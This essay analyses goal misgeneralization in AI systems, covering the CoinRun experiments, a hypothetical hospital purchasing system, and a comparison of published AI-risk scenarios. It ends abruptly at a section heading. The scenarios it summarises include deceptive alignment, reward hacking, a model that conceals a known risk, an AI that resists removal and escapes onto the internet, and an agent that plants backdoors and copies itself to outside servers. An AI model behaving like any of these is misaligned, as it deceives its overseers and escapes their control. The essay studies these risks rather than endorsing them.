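# Goal misgeneralization when deployment changes the world: judging scenarios in which AI failure appears late

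## The failure and the five claims it depends on

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine-learning system behaves as its designers wanted throughout training, then meets a new kind of situation where it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This happens even though nothing was wrong with the feedback it received. Researchers have repeatedly produced the failure in small simulated worlds. Readers of AI-risk scenarios, such as those by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, have suspected a much larger failure of the same type, in which AI systems serve people well through training and early use but go wrong once their own spread has changed the economy. Whether this is reasonable to expect depends on several separate claims, which must be judged on different evidence.

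### Shifts from outside and shifts from use

Developers train a system on a set of situations, such as old loan applications or video game levels. The training distribution is the mix of situations in that set, including how common each kind is. A distribution shift is a difference between that mix and the mix the system encounters in use.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car navigation app. A concert ends and the crowd drives home. An accident has partly blocked the main road, so the app recommends a small cross-country road as the fastest route. The accident is an outside shift, because it would have happened without the app. But then so many drivers take the advice that the small road jams, and the recommendation is wrong because people followed it. This is a deployment-induced shift, meaning that use of the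 system has changed the situations it faces. It can happen without anyone trying to game the app.

Perdomo and colleagues formalized the effect in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Once deployed, a model with parameters θ receives data from a new distribution, written D(θ) in that field, which depends on the model and differs from the training distribution. Developers usually respond by retraining on the new data. This helps for a while, but as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, deploying the retrained model shifts the data again.

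A jammed road is only a wrong forecast, though. For a wrong goal one needs a further idea.

### Competence in the service of the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition that best suits the larger scenario. It calls a model capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a short spell of extra training, gets the model to do the task well there. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view what it does without tuning as performing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal instead. The paper treats its account of capability as provisional, and it does not assume that the model represents a goal internally or wants anything.

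Two settings of a model's parameters can score equally well on the training data but make the model behave differently elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on the learning method's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts. A proxy goal is an unintended goal that produces the same behaviour as the intended one in most or all of training. A distinguishing situation is one in which the two goals call for different actions. If training contains no distinguishing situations, the model can learn the proxy goal even when all the feedback is correct.

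In capability misgeneralization, by contrast, a system becomes incompetent in new situations. Shah and colleagues show both this and goal misgeneralization in one simulated world. An agent earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training an expert bot that visits them correctly is often present, so following the bot earns reward. When the researchers flip the agent's view of the world upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replace the expert with a bot that always visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent avoids the obstacles skilfully but follows the bot and is penalized repeatedly, even though it can observe its past rewards. It scores far worse than it would have by moving at random. The distinction also matters for remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022)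 considers a system that plans with a learned model of how the world works. Improving that model should make the system less prone to incompetence, but if its goal is wrong, it will pursue that goal more competently.

In specification gaming, by contrast, the feedback rewards a flawed objective, which the system satisfies in a way its designers did not want. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera. Human supervisors rewarded it because it looked to them as if it had grasped the ball. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which calls this problem "goal misspecification", cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. Correcting the feedback would not eliminate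 goal misgeneralization. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), an agent trained on labels that are always correct may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give, and both policies are optimal on the training distribution.

In real products, it can be hard to tell goal misgeneralization from the effects of bad feedback. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralization because they thought the model had trained mostly on innocent questions, where an informative answer was the right one. But OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have rewarded answers like this, in which case the feedback was to blame. Shah and colleagues left the question open.

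The late failure at issue here does not require deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well because it expects this to serve a different goal later. A system with a proxy goal can act on it openly from the first day, and its conduct looks good as long as the proxy and the intended goal lead to the same actions. Many people who hear that an AI system behaved well for years and then did harm will picture deceptive alignment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats it as a special case of goal misgeneralization, one that also requires the system to know that it is a model in training and to use that knowledge strategically.

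Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that shows how ordinary this can be. It learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she liked to meet friends in restaurants, and it keeps booking restaurants after she has come to prefer video calls. In the dialogue they wrote for it, the assistant even misinforms her about vaccination to persuade her to eat out, but it had never planned to wait for a pandemic before misbehaving. The absence of a pandemic was a fixed feature of its training, like the absence of a major world war. Another fixed feature is that most buyers and sellers are people, which the use of AI systems could itself change. The same paper gives a small-scale example of such a change, in which an agent cuts down the trees its reward depends on.

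### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration of the failure uses CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game. The player starts at the left, gets past monsters and other obstacles, and wins by touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. They trained the agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. In the standard training levels, the coin sat at the far right end, against a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to a random spot that the agent could reach.

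The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. In every training level, a reward for reaching the end would have been given at the same moment as a reward for touching the coin. "Get to the right" was therefore a perfect proxy in training, and more training of the same kind could not have separated the two goals.

It is slightly hard to measure how often the agent went wrong, because any agent that runs right will hit many coins on the way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may well owe the difference to being better at surviving. They also watched it play and saw it jumping against the right-hand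 wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Several of them work for a company whose proprietary method the paper promotes, which is a reason for caution about their proposed solution but hardly about so simple a baseline. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible instead, and their agent's average reward barely changed. Langosco and colleagues found a somewhat weaker effect. Even their agents trained with no variation in the coin's position missed it less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so perhaps the coin attracted them slightly.

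The definition also requires that the agent be capable of the intended goal, and there is some evidence that it was. After a human had in effect told Armstrong and colleagues' agent which of two candidate rewards was right, it needed only 100,000 more training steps, a two-thousandth of the original training, to raise its score to 71.70%.

It is less clear which proxy the agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable so they could distinguish "move right" from "go to the wall". The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and went through it every time. But the part of the agent that estimates the value of each position rated the spot just before the wall highest. So even in a toy game, with full access to the system, identifying the goal takes an experiment designed for that purpose.

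Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agents do much better at test. The original 100,000 levels had different layouts and obstacles, which taught the agent to play well, but the coin's position was always the same, so the agent did not learn that the coin was the goal.

More recent work suggests that the failure is orderly outside this game too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects unlike anything in training. Although training had not specified how to choose between these objects, a single ranking for each agent predicted which of the two it would reach more often. The prediction was correct for 89.73% of held-out pairs. Goals from a first stage of training also tended to persist after a second stage with a different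 goal. These experiments used toy mazes and small networks, so they only modestly support claims about commercial systems.

### The scenario as five claims

CoinRun lacks two things that matter to the larger scenario. The researchers moved the coin; the agent's success did not move it. And there was no stretch of happy use between training and failure. To get from the experiment to an economy that goes wrong late, one has to hold all of the following:

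1. Training leaves a proxy goal in place. The feedback is correct, but distinguishing situations are too rare in training to dislodge the proxy.
2. Training covers early deployment well enough that the proxy does no visible harm. Early deployment is the period in which a system is in use but people still make most decisions and the economy works much as it did during training. Coverage is the extent to which training included the kinds of situation met in a given period of use.
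3. Wide use changes the environment so that the two goals separate, while the system's abilities survive the change.
4. That change comes late, after early deployment is over.
5. Correction fails or comes too late.

Some of these claims are in tension. Training has to be broad enough to cover early use but narrow enough to miss the situations that would have exposed the proxy. The environment has to change enough to make the proxy and the intended goal diverge, but not so much that the system stops functioning. Langosco and colleagues list two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization, training diverse enough to produce robust abilities and a proxy that diverges from the intended goal in the new setting, and they think both are easy to meet in real problems. They may be right, but that would support only the first claim and part of the third.

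An invented case shows how the failure depends on the five claims. A hospital group trains a system to buy gloves and syringes. The group wants the system to get what the wards need at the lowest cost, and it accurately scores each training purchase by what it finally paid for usable goods. The system instead learns to seek the biggest discount off the seller's list price. In training, both goals lead to the same purchases, because sellers' list prices for the same glove are similar and seldom change.

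For two years the system saves money. Meanwhile other hospitals install similar ones, until most orders in the market come from software that responds to discounts. Sellers find that a high list price with a deep discount wins the order. List prices and discounts both grow, and the hospitals eventually pay more than they did when clerks did the buying. The system still negotiates as well as ever, and every order openly records both the list price and the price paid. But the clerks have left by now, and because costs have risen at all the hospitals together, no single bill looks unusual.

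Suppose the first claim is false because a few percent of the training purchases involved sellers who padded their list prices. Then the system may well have learned to look at the price paid, as the agents learned to seek the coin when a few coins were moved in training, in which case padded list prices would not mislead it.

If coverage fails, some sellers were already padding prices in the month the system went live. The hospital overpays immediately, and a clerk who still checks orders notices. This is a warning shot (a small or medium accident that reveals a problem before it becomes catastrophic) rather than a late failure.

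The third claim can fail in two ways. Long contracts might keep list prices where they are, so that the proxy stays harmless permanently. Or the market might change so much that the system misreads the new contracts and orders huge quantities of the wrong gloves. That would be expensive, but it is capability misgeneralization, and people would notice it without an audit. An outside shift such as a factory fire could also make the goals diverge, but it is as likely to affect the first hospital to adopt the system as the last, so it gives no reason to expect trouble after wide adoption in particular.

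The fourth claim concerns how soon sellers react to AI buyers. Even if training matches the market perfectly on the first day, sellers might react when only one buyer in twenty is an AI. The learned and intended goals would then lead to different purchases while people still did most of the buying, and the other hospitals would learn from the few affected.

If correction works, the finance office compares this year's glove bill with one from before the systems arrived, the developer retrains on padded prices, and the damage is limited to one bad quarter. The scenario therefore requires something that prevents correction, such as having nobody left who can do the buying while the system is off.

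Because all five claims must hold, modest doubts about each add up. Someone who thinks each claim has an 80% chance of being true, given the earlier ones, should give the whole scenario about a one in three chance. The remaining two-thirds includes some unsafe outcomes. For example, a hospital that overpays in the first month has still bought a system with the wrong goal, even though it finds out sooner.

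## Finding the failure in published scenarios

Before weighing the five claims against evidence, it is worth checking whether a given scenario makes them at all. In plenty of stories AI serves people well and harms them later, but many of the authors had a different cause in mind, such as a badly chosen objective or a system that was waiting for its chance. Four questions help to tell these apart:

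1. What did the developers train the system to do, and what did it learn to pursue?
2. Was the feedback correct?
3. What did the use of the system change in the world?
4. Would the same system have kept behaving well if the world had stayed as it was?

All four questions have the right answer for the invented glove-buying system. It learned to seek discounts even though the hospital group scored it accurately, and it would have kept saving money if the spread of such systems had not led sellers to inflate their list prices. Only the question about use has the wrong answer for Alice's restaurant-booking assistant, because using it did not cause the pandemic.

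It can be hard to tell from the training data whether the feedback was correct. For example, a police system might be rewarded for reducing the number of reported crimes. If people in the training data always report crimes, the score looks correct on every example. One way to settle such cases is to imagine resuming training with the same scoring method after the world has changed. The hospital's score would now penalize the system for being misled by padded discounts, so more training would help. The police system's score would reward it for discouraging victims from reporting crimes, so more training would make things worse. The police system's objective was therefore bad from the start, although nobody could have seen this in the training data.

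The question about an unchanged world also assumes an unchanged system, because a system that developers keep making more capable may find harmful options even if the world stays the same. A deceptively aligned system might still pass this test, since it would behave well as long as it had no opportunity to do otherwise. So one also has to ask why the system behaved well. The glove buyer did so because large discounts and low prices happened to go together, while a deceptive system does so because it expects to benefit. A scenario that relies on deception needs its own evidence, so the classification below keeps it separate.

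### Does "distribution shift" explain anything?

These questions assume that a change in the world helps to explain the failure. Richard Ngo, first author of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, disputed this in an exchange with Daniel Dewey, another AI safety researcher. Dewey had proposed that a model's misbehaviour after deployment usually has one of two explanations. Either the model behaved that way in training too and nobody noticed that the behaviour was bad, which he called evaluation breakdown, or its developers never trained it on similar enough situations, which he called high-level distribution shift. He thought that these two problems made up a large part of the possible failures, though he didn't claim that the idea was new or that it would cover every future training method.

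Ngo objected with two cases. One is a model that grows more intelligent during training, in an environment that never changes, until it realizes that it could turn on its developers. The other is humans. In their ancestral environment, people developed the skills and goals that make them dangerous to other animals, and then used those skills and goals to transform that environment. Ngo concluded that the shift was a result of the underlying problem. He added that everything in the real world undergoes distribution shift all the time, so the concept rules out very little.

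Dewey thought that both cases fitted his scheme. If a model discovers harmful behaviour as it gets smarter, then either its developers fail to recognize the behaviour as harmful, or the situations that bring it out occur in use but not in training. Good behaviour by an earlier version in those situations is no reason to expect it from the current one. For the human case, he imagined an overseer of evolution trying to produce people who reproduce well but do little harm to other species. The plan works in the ancestral environment, but the humans then change their environment and do a great deal of harm in the situations they have created. Dewey thought the distribution had clearly shifted, and that the overseer might wish they had kept the humans in a sandbox where the mix of situations stayed the same.

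Ngo replied that on this definition any catastrophic misbehaviour is a distribution shift, simply because the agent caused no catastrophes in training. He accepted that shifts happen on the way to catastrophes but didn't think this was an interesting way to describe catastrophes. He said it was a bit like saying that the main problem in making humans safe is that some of them now live in different places from their ancestors. He admitted the analogy was unfair, but he thought the danger from humans came from their cognition.

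He is right that "the world was different" doesn't explain a failure by itself. The market in which a hospital buys gloves will differ from the training data in thousands of ways, nearly all of them harmless. Explaining the failure requires identifying what the system itself learned to pursue. His example of a model that keeps getting smarter also shows that some dangerous failures can occur without any change in the environment.

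But Dewey's framing helps developers see where to look. If they suspect that the system is pursuing discounts, they can work out that padded list prices would reveal this, and test it with some. The claim is also not a tautology if whoever makes it has to name, before the failure happens, the feature of the world that will change and the two goals that will then lead to different behavior. We can reasonably hold scenario writers to that standard.

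I would add that Ngo's claim fits a species that reshapes its surroundings by its own intelligence better than it fits an economy.

 

Sellers changed the glove market in response to the many hospitals that had adopted glove-buying systems. No single system caused the change, and a much less capable program that also favored discounts would have had the same effect. The navigation app that jams a country road is similar. How many people use a system, and how others respond to it, can matter more than how it makes decisions.

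### Objectives that were wrong from the start

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes failures with different causes in its two parts. Part I starts from the fact that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. Persuading Bob to vote for Alice is easier than helping him work out whether he should, and reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it lets people search a huge number of strategies. People build proxies for what they care about, and over time the proxies stop matching it. Companies pursue profit, eventually mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces end up hiding their failures and suppressing complaints.

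For a while, people can fix these problems by improving the measures and adding restrictions, but eventually the arrangement becomes too complicated for people to reason about and repair. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a while, and educated observers can argue in good faith about whether the AI systems' purposes are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

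The word "proxy" can mislead here, because Christiano uses it for measures that people choose as objectives, not for goals that a system picks up despite correct feedback. If the police system in Part I went back into training late in the story, it would still score higher for suppressing a complaint, so the cause is a bad objective. Part I resembles misgeneralization in its timing, since the measure and the real goal agree at first and diverge later. But much of that divergence comes from the system getting better at finding strategies, and a clever enough system could suppress complaints in today's world.

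Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) makes the bad objective explicit. ("Outer alignment" is the match between the objective used in training and what the designers want.) The machines in it look for plans whose results people will judge to be good in hindsight. Early on, a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and produces a great quarterly report with no revenue behind it. There is also a Ponzi scheme, which customers discover months later. Developers respond by deploying systems that avoid human disapproval over longer and longer periods. This helps for a time, but machines can still earn approval by controlling what people see. Machines that build and defend sensor networks leave holes for attackers who will help make things look good. Finally, machines hack the cameras and seize the data centres so that people keep receiving good news.

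The divergence thus appears early, in small scandals, and becomes catastrophic late. Christiano assumed that the machines' intentions were natural generalizations of their training objectives, and he called this one of the least realistic parts of the story. He thought there was a pretty good chance that machines trained to make things look good would really be trying to do something quite different, in which case they would conspire to disempower people much earlier. Adding misgeneralized goals to this story therefore brings the disaster forward, which is a problem for anyone who expects such goals to show up late. But he was thinking of machines that conspire, and a purchasing system that favors discounts can fail without conspiring.

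Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, wrote two scenarios in which the machines maximize production instead of approval. In Flash Economy, a breakthrough makes several systems superintelligent within months, and each takes over a large share of an industry such as construction or electricity. The first year seems wonderful, since much of humanity gets free housing and food and the systems influence the news to keep people pleased. By the second year, people depend on the machine economy and can no longer effectively oppose it. Eventually it depletes or destroys the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

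Production Web reaches a similar outcome over several years, with no sudden jump in capability. Systems built for particular market niches form a network without much deliberate planning, and the people who might stop it are profiting from it or have come under its influence. The signs that humanity is losing control are fairly obvious along the way.

In both stories, the developers rewarded production, and another round of training on the same objective would reward the machines for using up the water. The failures look as if deployment caused them because more production is mostly good for people while they run the economy and buy what it makes, but stops being good once the machines produce for one another. Either story would be goal misgeneralization with a small rewrite in which the developers rewarded actual benefit to people, and the systems learned to pursue production because the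 two had always gone together in training.

Critch and Christiano disagree about how much of the problem lies in individual machines. Critch doubts that aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions is technically enough to keep humanity safe when many systems and companies interact. Christiano agrees that AI brings other existential risks, but he thinks such alignment would be enough to avoid the particular disaster in Production Web. He insists that every machine in his own story is misaligned, and that none is trying to help people but failing because of how the machines interact. On Critch's reading, Production Web is therefore a failure of institutions, while on Christiano's it results mainly from bad objectives, and neither reading requires goal misgeneralization.

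### Systems that wait for their chance

Part II of *What failure looks like* comes closer to goal misgeneralization. Christiano supposes that training searches through many possible policies that understand the world well. Some of these seek influence, either for its own sake or to serve another goal, and they can score well even when the feedback is correct, because performing well helps them gain influence. He says he doesn't know how often this would happen. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, which suggests that such policies are common. But training modifies successful policies gradually, so it may reach ones that do roughly the right thing before they are sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

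At first the influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated corporation absconds with money. Meanwhile, society automates so much that it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. The systems then have more to gain from controlling what comes after a collapse than from continuing to cooperate, so they stop behaving as intended.

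In Part II, the widespread use of AI has created the decisive condition, and the same systems might have kept behaving well in a less automated world. The only clear difference from the glove story is the reason for their good behavior. The systems in Part II behaved well to gain influence, which makes this mainly a story about deception.

Christiano also describes a cascade that would not require every system to be deceptive. He expects the catastrophe to come in a period of vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail in response to a local shock. Their failures enlarge the disturbance, which pushes more systems further from their training distribution, and those systems start failing too.

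Whether the cascade involves goal misgeneralization depends on how the systems fail, which Christiano leaves open. He calls the machines "potentially brittle" and expects people and institutions to break down alongside them, which sounds more like lost competence. A power-grid controller that misread an unfamiliar pattern of demand and shut down at random would have lost competence. It would be goal misgeneralization if the controller skilfully protected its transformers by cutting power to hospitals, because protecting equipment and serving patients had never conflicted in training. Christiano warns that real cases may be hard to classify, since there is no clear line between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that was never pursuing it.

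*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, places the divergence inside a company called OpenBrain, where each model helps build and align the next. According to computer scientist Boaz Barak's summary in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a model called Agent-4 is very misaligned and deceptively ensures that its successor is even more misaligned. In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain discovers the problem and shuts Agent-4 down.

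AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), makes two main changes: OpenBrain now has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being removed. Before Agent-4 appears, one of the rivals releases a model called Neuro-2, and a hospital network has it update the software for its medication dispensers. Neuro-2 removes a rarely triggered safety check to make the code faster. Weeks later, the system dispenses extra doses under heavy load and four intensive-care patients die. The logs show that Neuro-2 had identified the risk and didn't tell the engineers.

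The likely cause in this scenario is a flawed objective, and the harm comes early, although it may look like the system went wrong when conditions changed. The model had already done the wrong thing when it delivered the update. Heavy load is ordinary in a hospital, and Neuro-2's use did not cause it. The developer's safety team connects the deaths with reward hacking, another name for specification gaming, which had become harder to spot.

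*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* contains no late goal misgeneralization. Agent-4 appears inside OpenBrain in September 2027 with long-term goals already opposed to those of its makers. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, later arranges its own release on the internet, and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. The story ends with a deal that gives Agent-4 and a Chinese model three-quarters of outer space. AI has by then caused mass unemployment and much political upheaval, but these changes did not make Agent-4 misaligned. The story's diagrams use colours to show how well each model is aligned with its developers. In April 2027, before the wave of deployment that causes the unemployment, they mark all but one of the models as misaligned, though these mostly follow instructions. Agent-4 would have plotted against OpenBrain even if the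 world had not changed, and the same is true of the misaligned models in *AI 2027*.

### Failures among machines and institutions

The researcher Sammy Martin devised the scenario Automated War by varying the assumptions of earlier scenarios. Countries give AI systems control of drone armies, automated factories and surveillance. The systems represent their operators' goals well, but their design has flaws that become apparent only once they can act largely without human feedback. The systems are bad at modelling one another and at predicting whether they would win a fight over resources. This leads to arms races and then to destructive wars that they have committed in advance to fighting.

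Of the scenarios considered here, this one perhaps comes closest to the timing that late goal misgeneralization requires. The flaw is hard to find in testing, doesn't show in early use, and appears once the world is full of other AI systems. But it is mainly capability misgeneralization, because the systems misjudge their opponents and their chances. Martin adds a failure of intentions, since the operators can't simply tell the systems to stand down, but he doesn't trace it to a proxy goal left over from training.

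*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, attributes the failure to institutions. Economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If AI can supply these instead, institutions have less reason to serve people, who may lose influence even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. This resembles goal misgeneralization in that what institutions needed and what people needed went together until AI spread. But here an economy or a state stops serving people, and correct training feedback for every AI system would not prevent that. Late goal misgeneralization could make the process worse, but the argument does not depend on it.

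*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios. In one, called Big AI, agents do an estimated 40% of the cognitive work in the American economy by 2029. A late failure needs this kind of economic change, yet the agents largely go on doing what people ask, with occasional costly errors. In one ending, the trouble comes from unemployment and inequality. In the other, three dominant companies threaten to withdraw their services from places that regulate them. Changing the economy is evidently not enough for a story of goal misgeneralization, and the writer also has to give the systems a proxy goal that the change will expose.

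In the Plateau scenario, progress slows. Agents learn to trick the software that grades them, which is specification gaming. In the darker ending, criminals use freely available models for hacking. Neither ending involves late goal misgeneralization.

Goal misgeneralization may play a part in Diplomacy, another scenario in the set. The company FrontierAI has trained its agent, Nova, to pursue long-term goals and improvise within constraints. Nova comes to treat company restrictions as obstacles to solving problems. While helping engineers with cybersecurity, it secretly inserts backdoors into the company's systems, but the company shuts off that copy before it can use them. Each user then gets a fresh copy with no memory of this, and Nova mostly behaves. FrontierAI releases Nova in September 2027 and, to serve millions of users, runs it on less secure servers belonging to other firms. One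 user keeps demanding fast profits from cryptocurrency. Nova finds a backdoor that the earlier copy inserted, copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mainly by phishing and emptying people's digital wallets.

Deployment did matter here, because Nova's popularity put it on weaker servers and in front of more kinds of users. Otherwise, the backdoors might have stayed unused. But Nova had planted them months before its release, so its good record was partly misleading. The breach also came within months, while the economy still worked much as before. Özcan and colleagues assume throughout this scenario that heavy reinforcement learning teaches models to game their objectives and to deceive. Goal misgeneralization brought out by deployment is therefore at most one part of the incident.

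Barak, of OpenAI and Harvard, writes about several kinds of bad outcome, including misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. If the arrival of very advanced AI goes badly, he thinks the most likely story is a "hot mess" with no single cause. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their richest clients. After a terrorist attack carried out with AI, the American government restricts new models to the laboratories and national security. China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. Institutions do most of the damage in this story, and misaligned models appear only briefly, when one or two internal systems act in the outside world without authorization.

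The idea of "bounded misalignment" in Barak's essay is more relevant. He thinks that when current models fail at a task, the failure is still related to the task. They may follow an instruction too literally, or pursue it so eagerly that they violate common sense, but they generally do not pretend to do one thing while secretly pursuing another. He argues from this that scenarios like *AI 2027* are less likely than they once seemed, though he grants that scheming could still emerge in more capable models.

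Even if Barak is right, his argument does little to rule out late goal misgeneralization. A purchasing system that chases discounts would count as boundedly misaligned, because its goal is closely related to its task and it hides nothing. Barak warns that bounded misalignment could do great harm as people use AI for more important things. He develops the example of using AI to build better AI, where he expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink from one model to the next. The AI systems change in that example, but he does not describe a fixed system in a changing economy.

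The table gives the main cause in each scenario and states whether late goal misgeneralization, without deception, plays any part.

| Scenario | When the divergence shows | Main cause | Late goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | Gradually, with no clear turning point | Bad objective | Absent |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | When society could no longer recover from many systems failing together | Deception | Possible component of the cascade |
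| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Early in small scandals, catastrophically later | Bad objective | Absent |
| Flash Economy | From about the second year | Bad objective | Absent |
| Production Web | Over several years, with visible signs | Bad objective and institutions | Absent |
| Automated War | When systems act largely without human feedback | Capability misgeneralization | Absent |
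| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Gradually | Institutions | Not required |
| *AI 2027* | During development | Deception | Absent |
| AI Futures Project's competing AIs | Weeks after the update for Neuro-2, during development for Agent-4 | Bad objective, then deception | Absent |
| The Plateau, by Özcan and colleagues | In training, then through criminal use | Bad objective and misuse | Absent |
| Big AI, by Özcan and colleagues | As dependence on AI grows | Institutions | Absent |
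| Diplomacy, by Özcan and colleagues | Before release in secret, publicly within months | Bad objective and deception | Possible component |
| Barak's "hot mess" | At no single point | Institutions | Absent |

Late goal misgeneralization is not the main cause of failure in any of these scenarios, so they are not independent arguments for expecting it. They do show that informed people find it plausible for AI to look good early and do harm later, but for several different reasons. Its absence as a main cause is not much evidence against it either, because scenario writers need a plot, and a scheming AI or a greedy company makes a better plot than a purchasing program that is slightly wrong about what counts as a bargain.

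### What the experts were asked

Readers sometimes look to a survey for the probability of such scenarios. In it, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked leading researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and to divide the probability among kinds of scenario. Clarke and Martin reported some of the results in 2021. On average, the researchers gave 16% to a single system that rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes over, 16% to Part II of *What failure looks like*, 18% to Part I, 26% to war and misuse, and 25% to other scenarios.

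These figures are mainly of historical interest, since respondents gave them before the current generation of AI systems existed. They also don't measure the probability of late goal misgeneralization. The question told respondents to assume that an AI-caused catastrophe had happened, so someone could give Part I 18% while thinking such a catastrophe very unlikely. The categories group scenarios by plot rather than by cause. Someone worried about proxy goals that diverge from the intended goals late might have put that worry under Part I, Part II or "other", and the averages don't show which. The survey also excluded failures that didn't threaten humanity's future, such as one that raised every hospital's costs for years.

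## Testing whether training separates the intended goal from a proxy

The first of the five claims is that situations distinguishing the intended goal from a proxy are too rare in training to correct a system that pursues the proxy. The standard CoinRun levels contained none, but real training data usually contains some. A hospital group's purchasing records, for example, will include a seller who padded a list price. The claim therefore depends on how many such cases a system needs in training and what it learns if there are too few.

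### How rare is too rare

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalized the problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a situation a level and a rule for choosing actions a policy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, so training on that level cannot penalize a policy that is best for the proxy. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy scores more than C points below the best possible score for the intended goal, where the analyst chooses C. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. The situation is dangerous when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

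The first theorem follows mostly from simple arithmetic. Scores run from 0 to 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most one point on each distinguishing level, so its average training score is at most α below the best. Training is never perfect, so the paper assumes that it may stop at any policy whose average score is within a small margin ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training may therefore stop at a policy that pursues the proxy and, in deployment, falls short by more than β times C on average.

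For example, suppose one training purchase in a thousand involves a padded list price (α = 0.001), and a glove buyer that chases discounts loses 1 point on each of these and nothing elsewhere. Its average training score is then 0.001 below a perfect buyer's. Suppose also that scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 across purchases. Over 10,000 purchases, the standard error of the average is 0.3/√10,000 = 0.003, which is three times the loss, so the loss is too small to distinguish from noise. Over a million purchases, the standard error falls to 0.0003, which is small enough to detect the loss. If the market then changes until nine purchases in ten involve padded prices (β = 0.9), the average loss rises to 0.9, or 900 times the training loss.

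Developers can look at more than the average. About ten of the 10,000 purchases would have padded prices, and the system would have failed on all ten. Anyone who sorted the purchases by how far the list price exceeded the usual price would notice these failures. But a developer who knew to sort them that way could also have added more purchases with padded prices to the training set.

The theorem shows only that a bad outcome is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left out the learning method's built-in biases, and they give no way to calculate ε for a commercial system. So they also ran experiments in three maze games with a mouse. In one game, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy is to go to the corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests.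 Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy. The test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that still collects every key wastes time.

The researchers varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. With ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, the agents pursued the proxy in the corner game and the key game until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish game about 1% was enough, and much longer training helped slightly. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% made a large difference in CoinRun. The share needed differs at least tenfold between simple games, which is a reason to distrust any general rule about how many counterexamples are enough.

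These thresholds are surprisingly high, because they show that training can fail to correct a loss large enough for developers to measure. By the arithmetic above, a loss of one point on every hundredth episode would show in an average over 10,000 episodes. Yet at that share, ordinary training still produced the wrong goal in two of the three games.

### Letting an adversary choose the training levels

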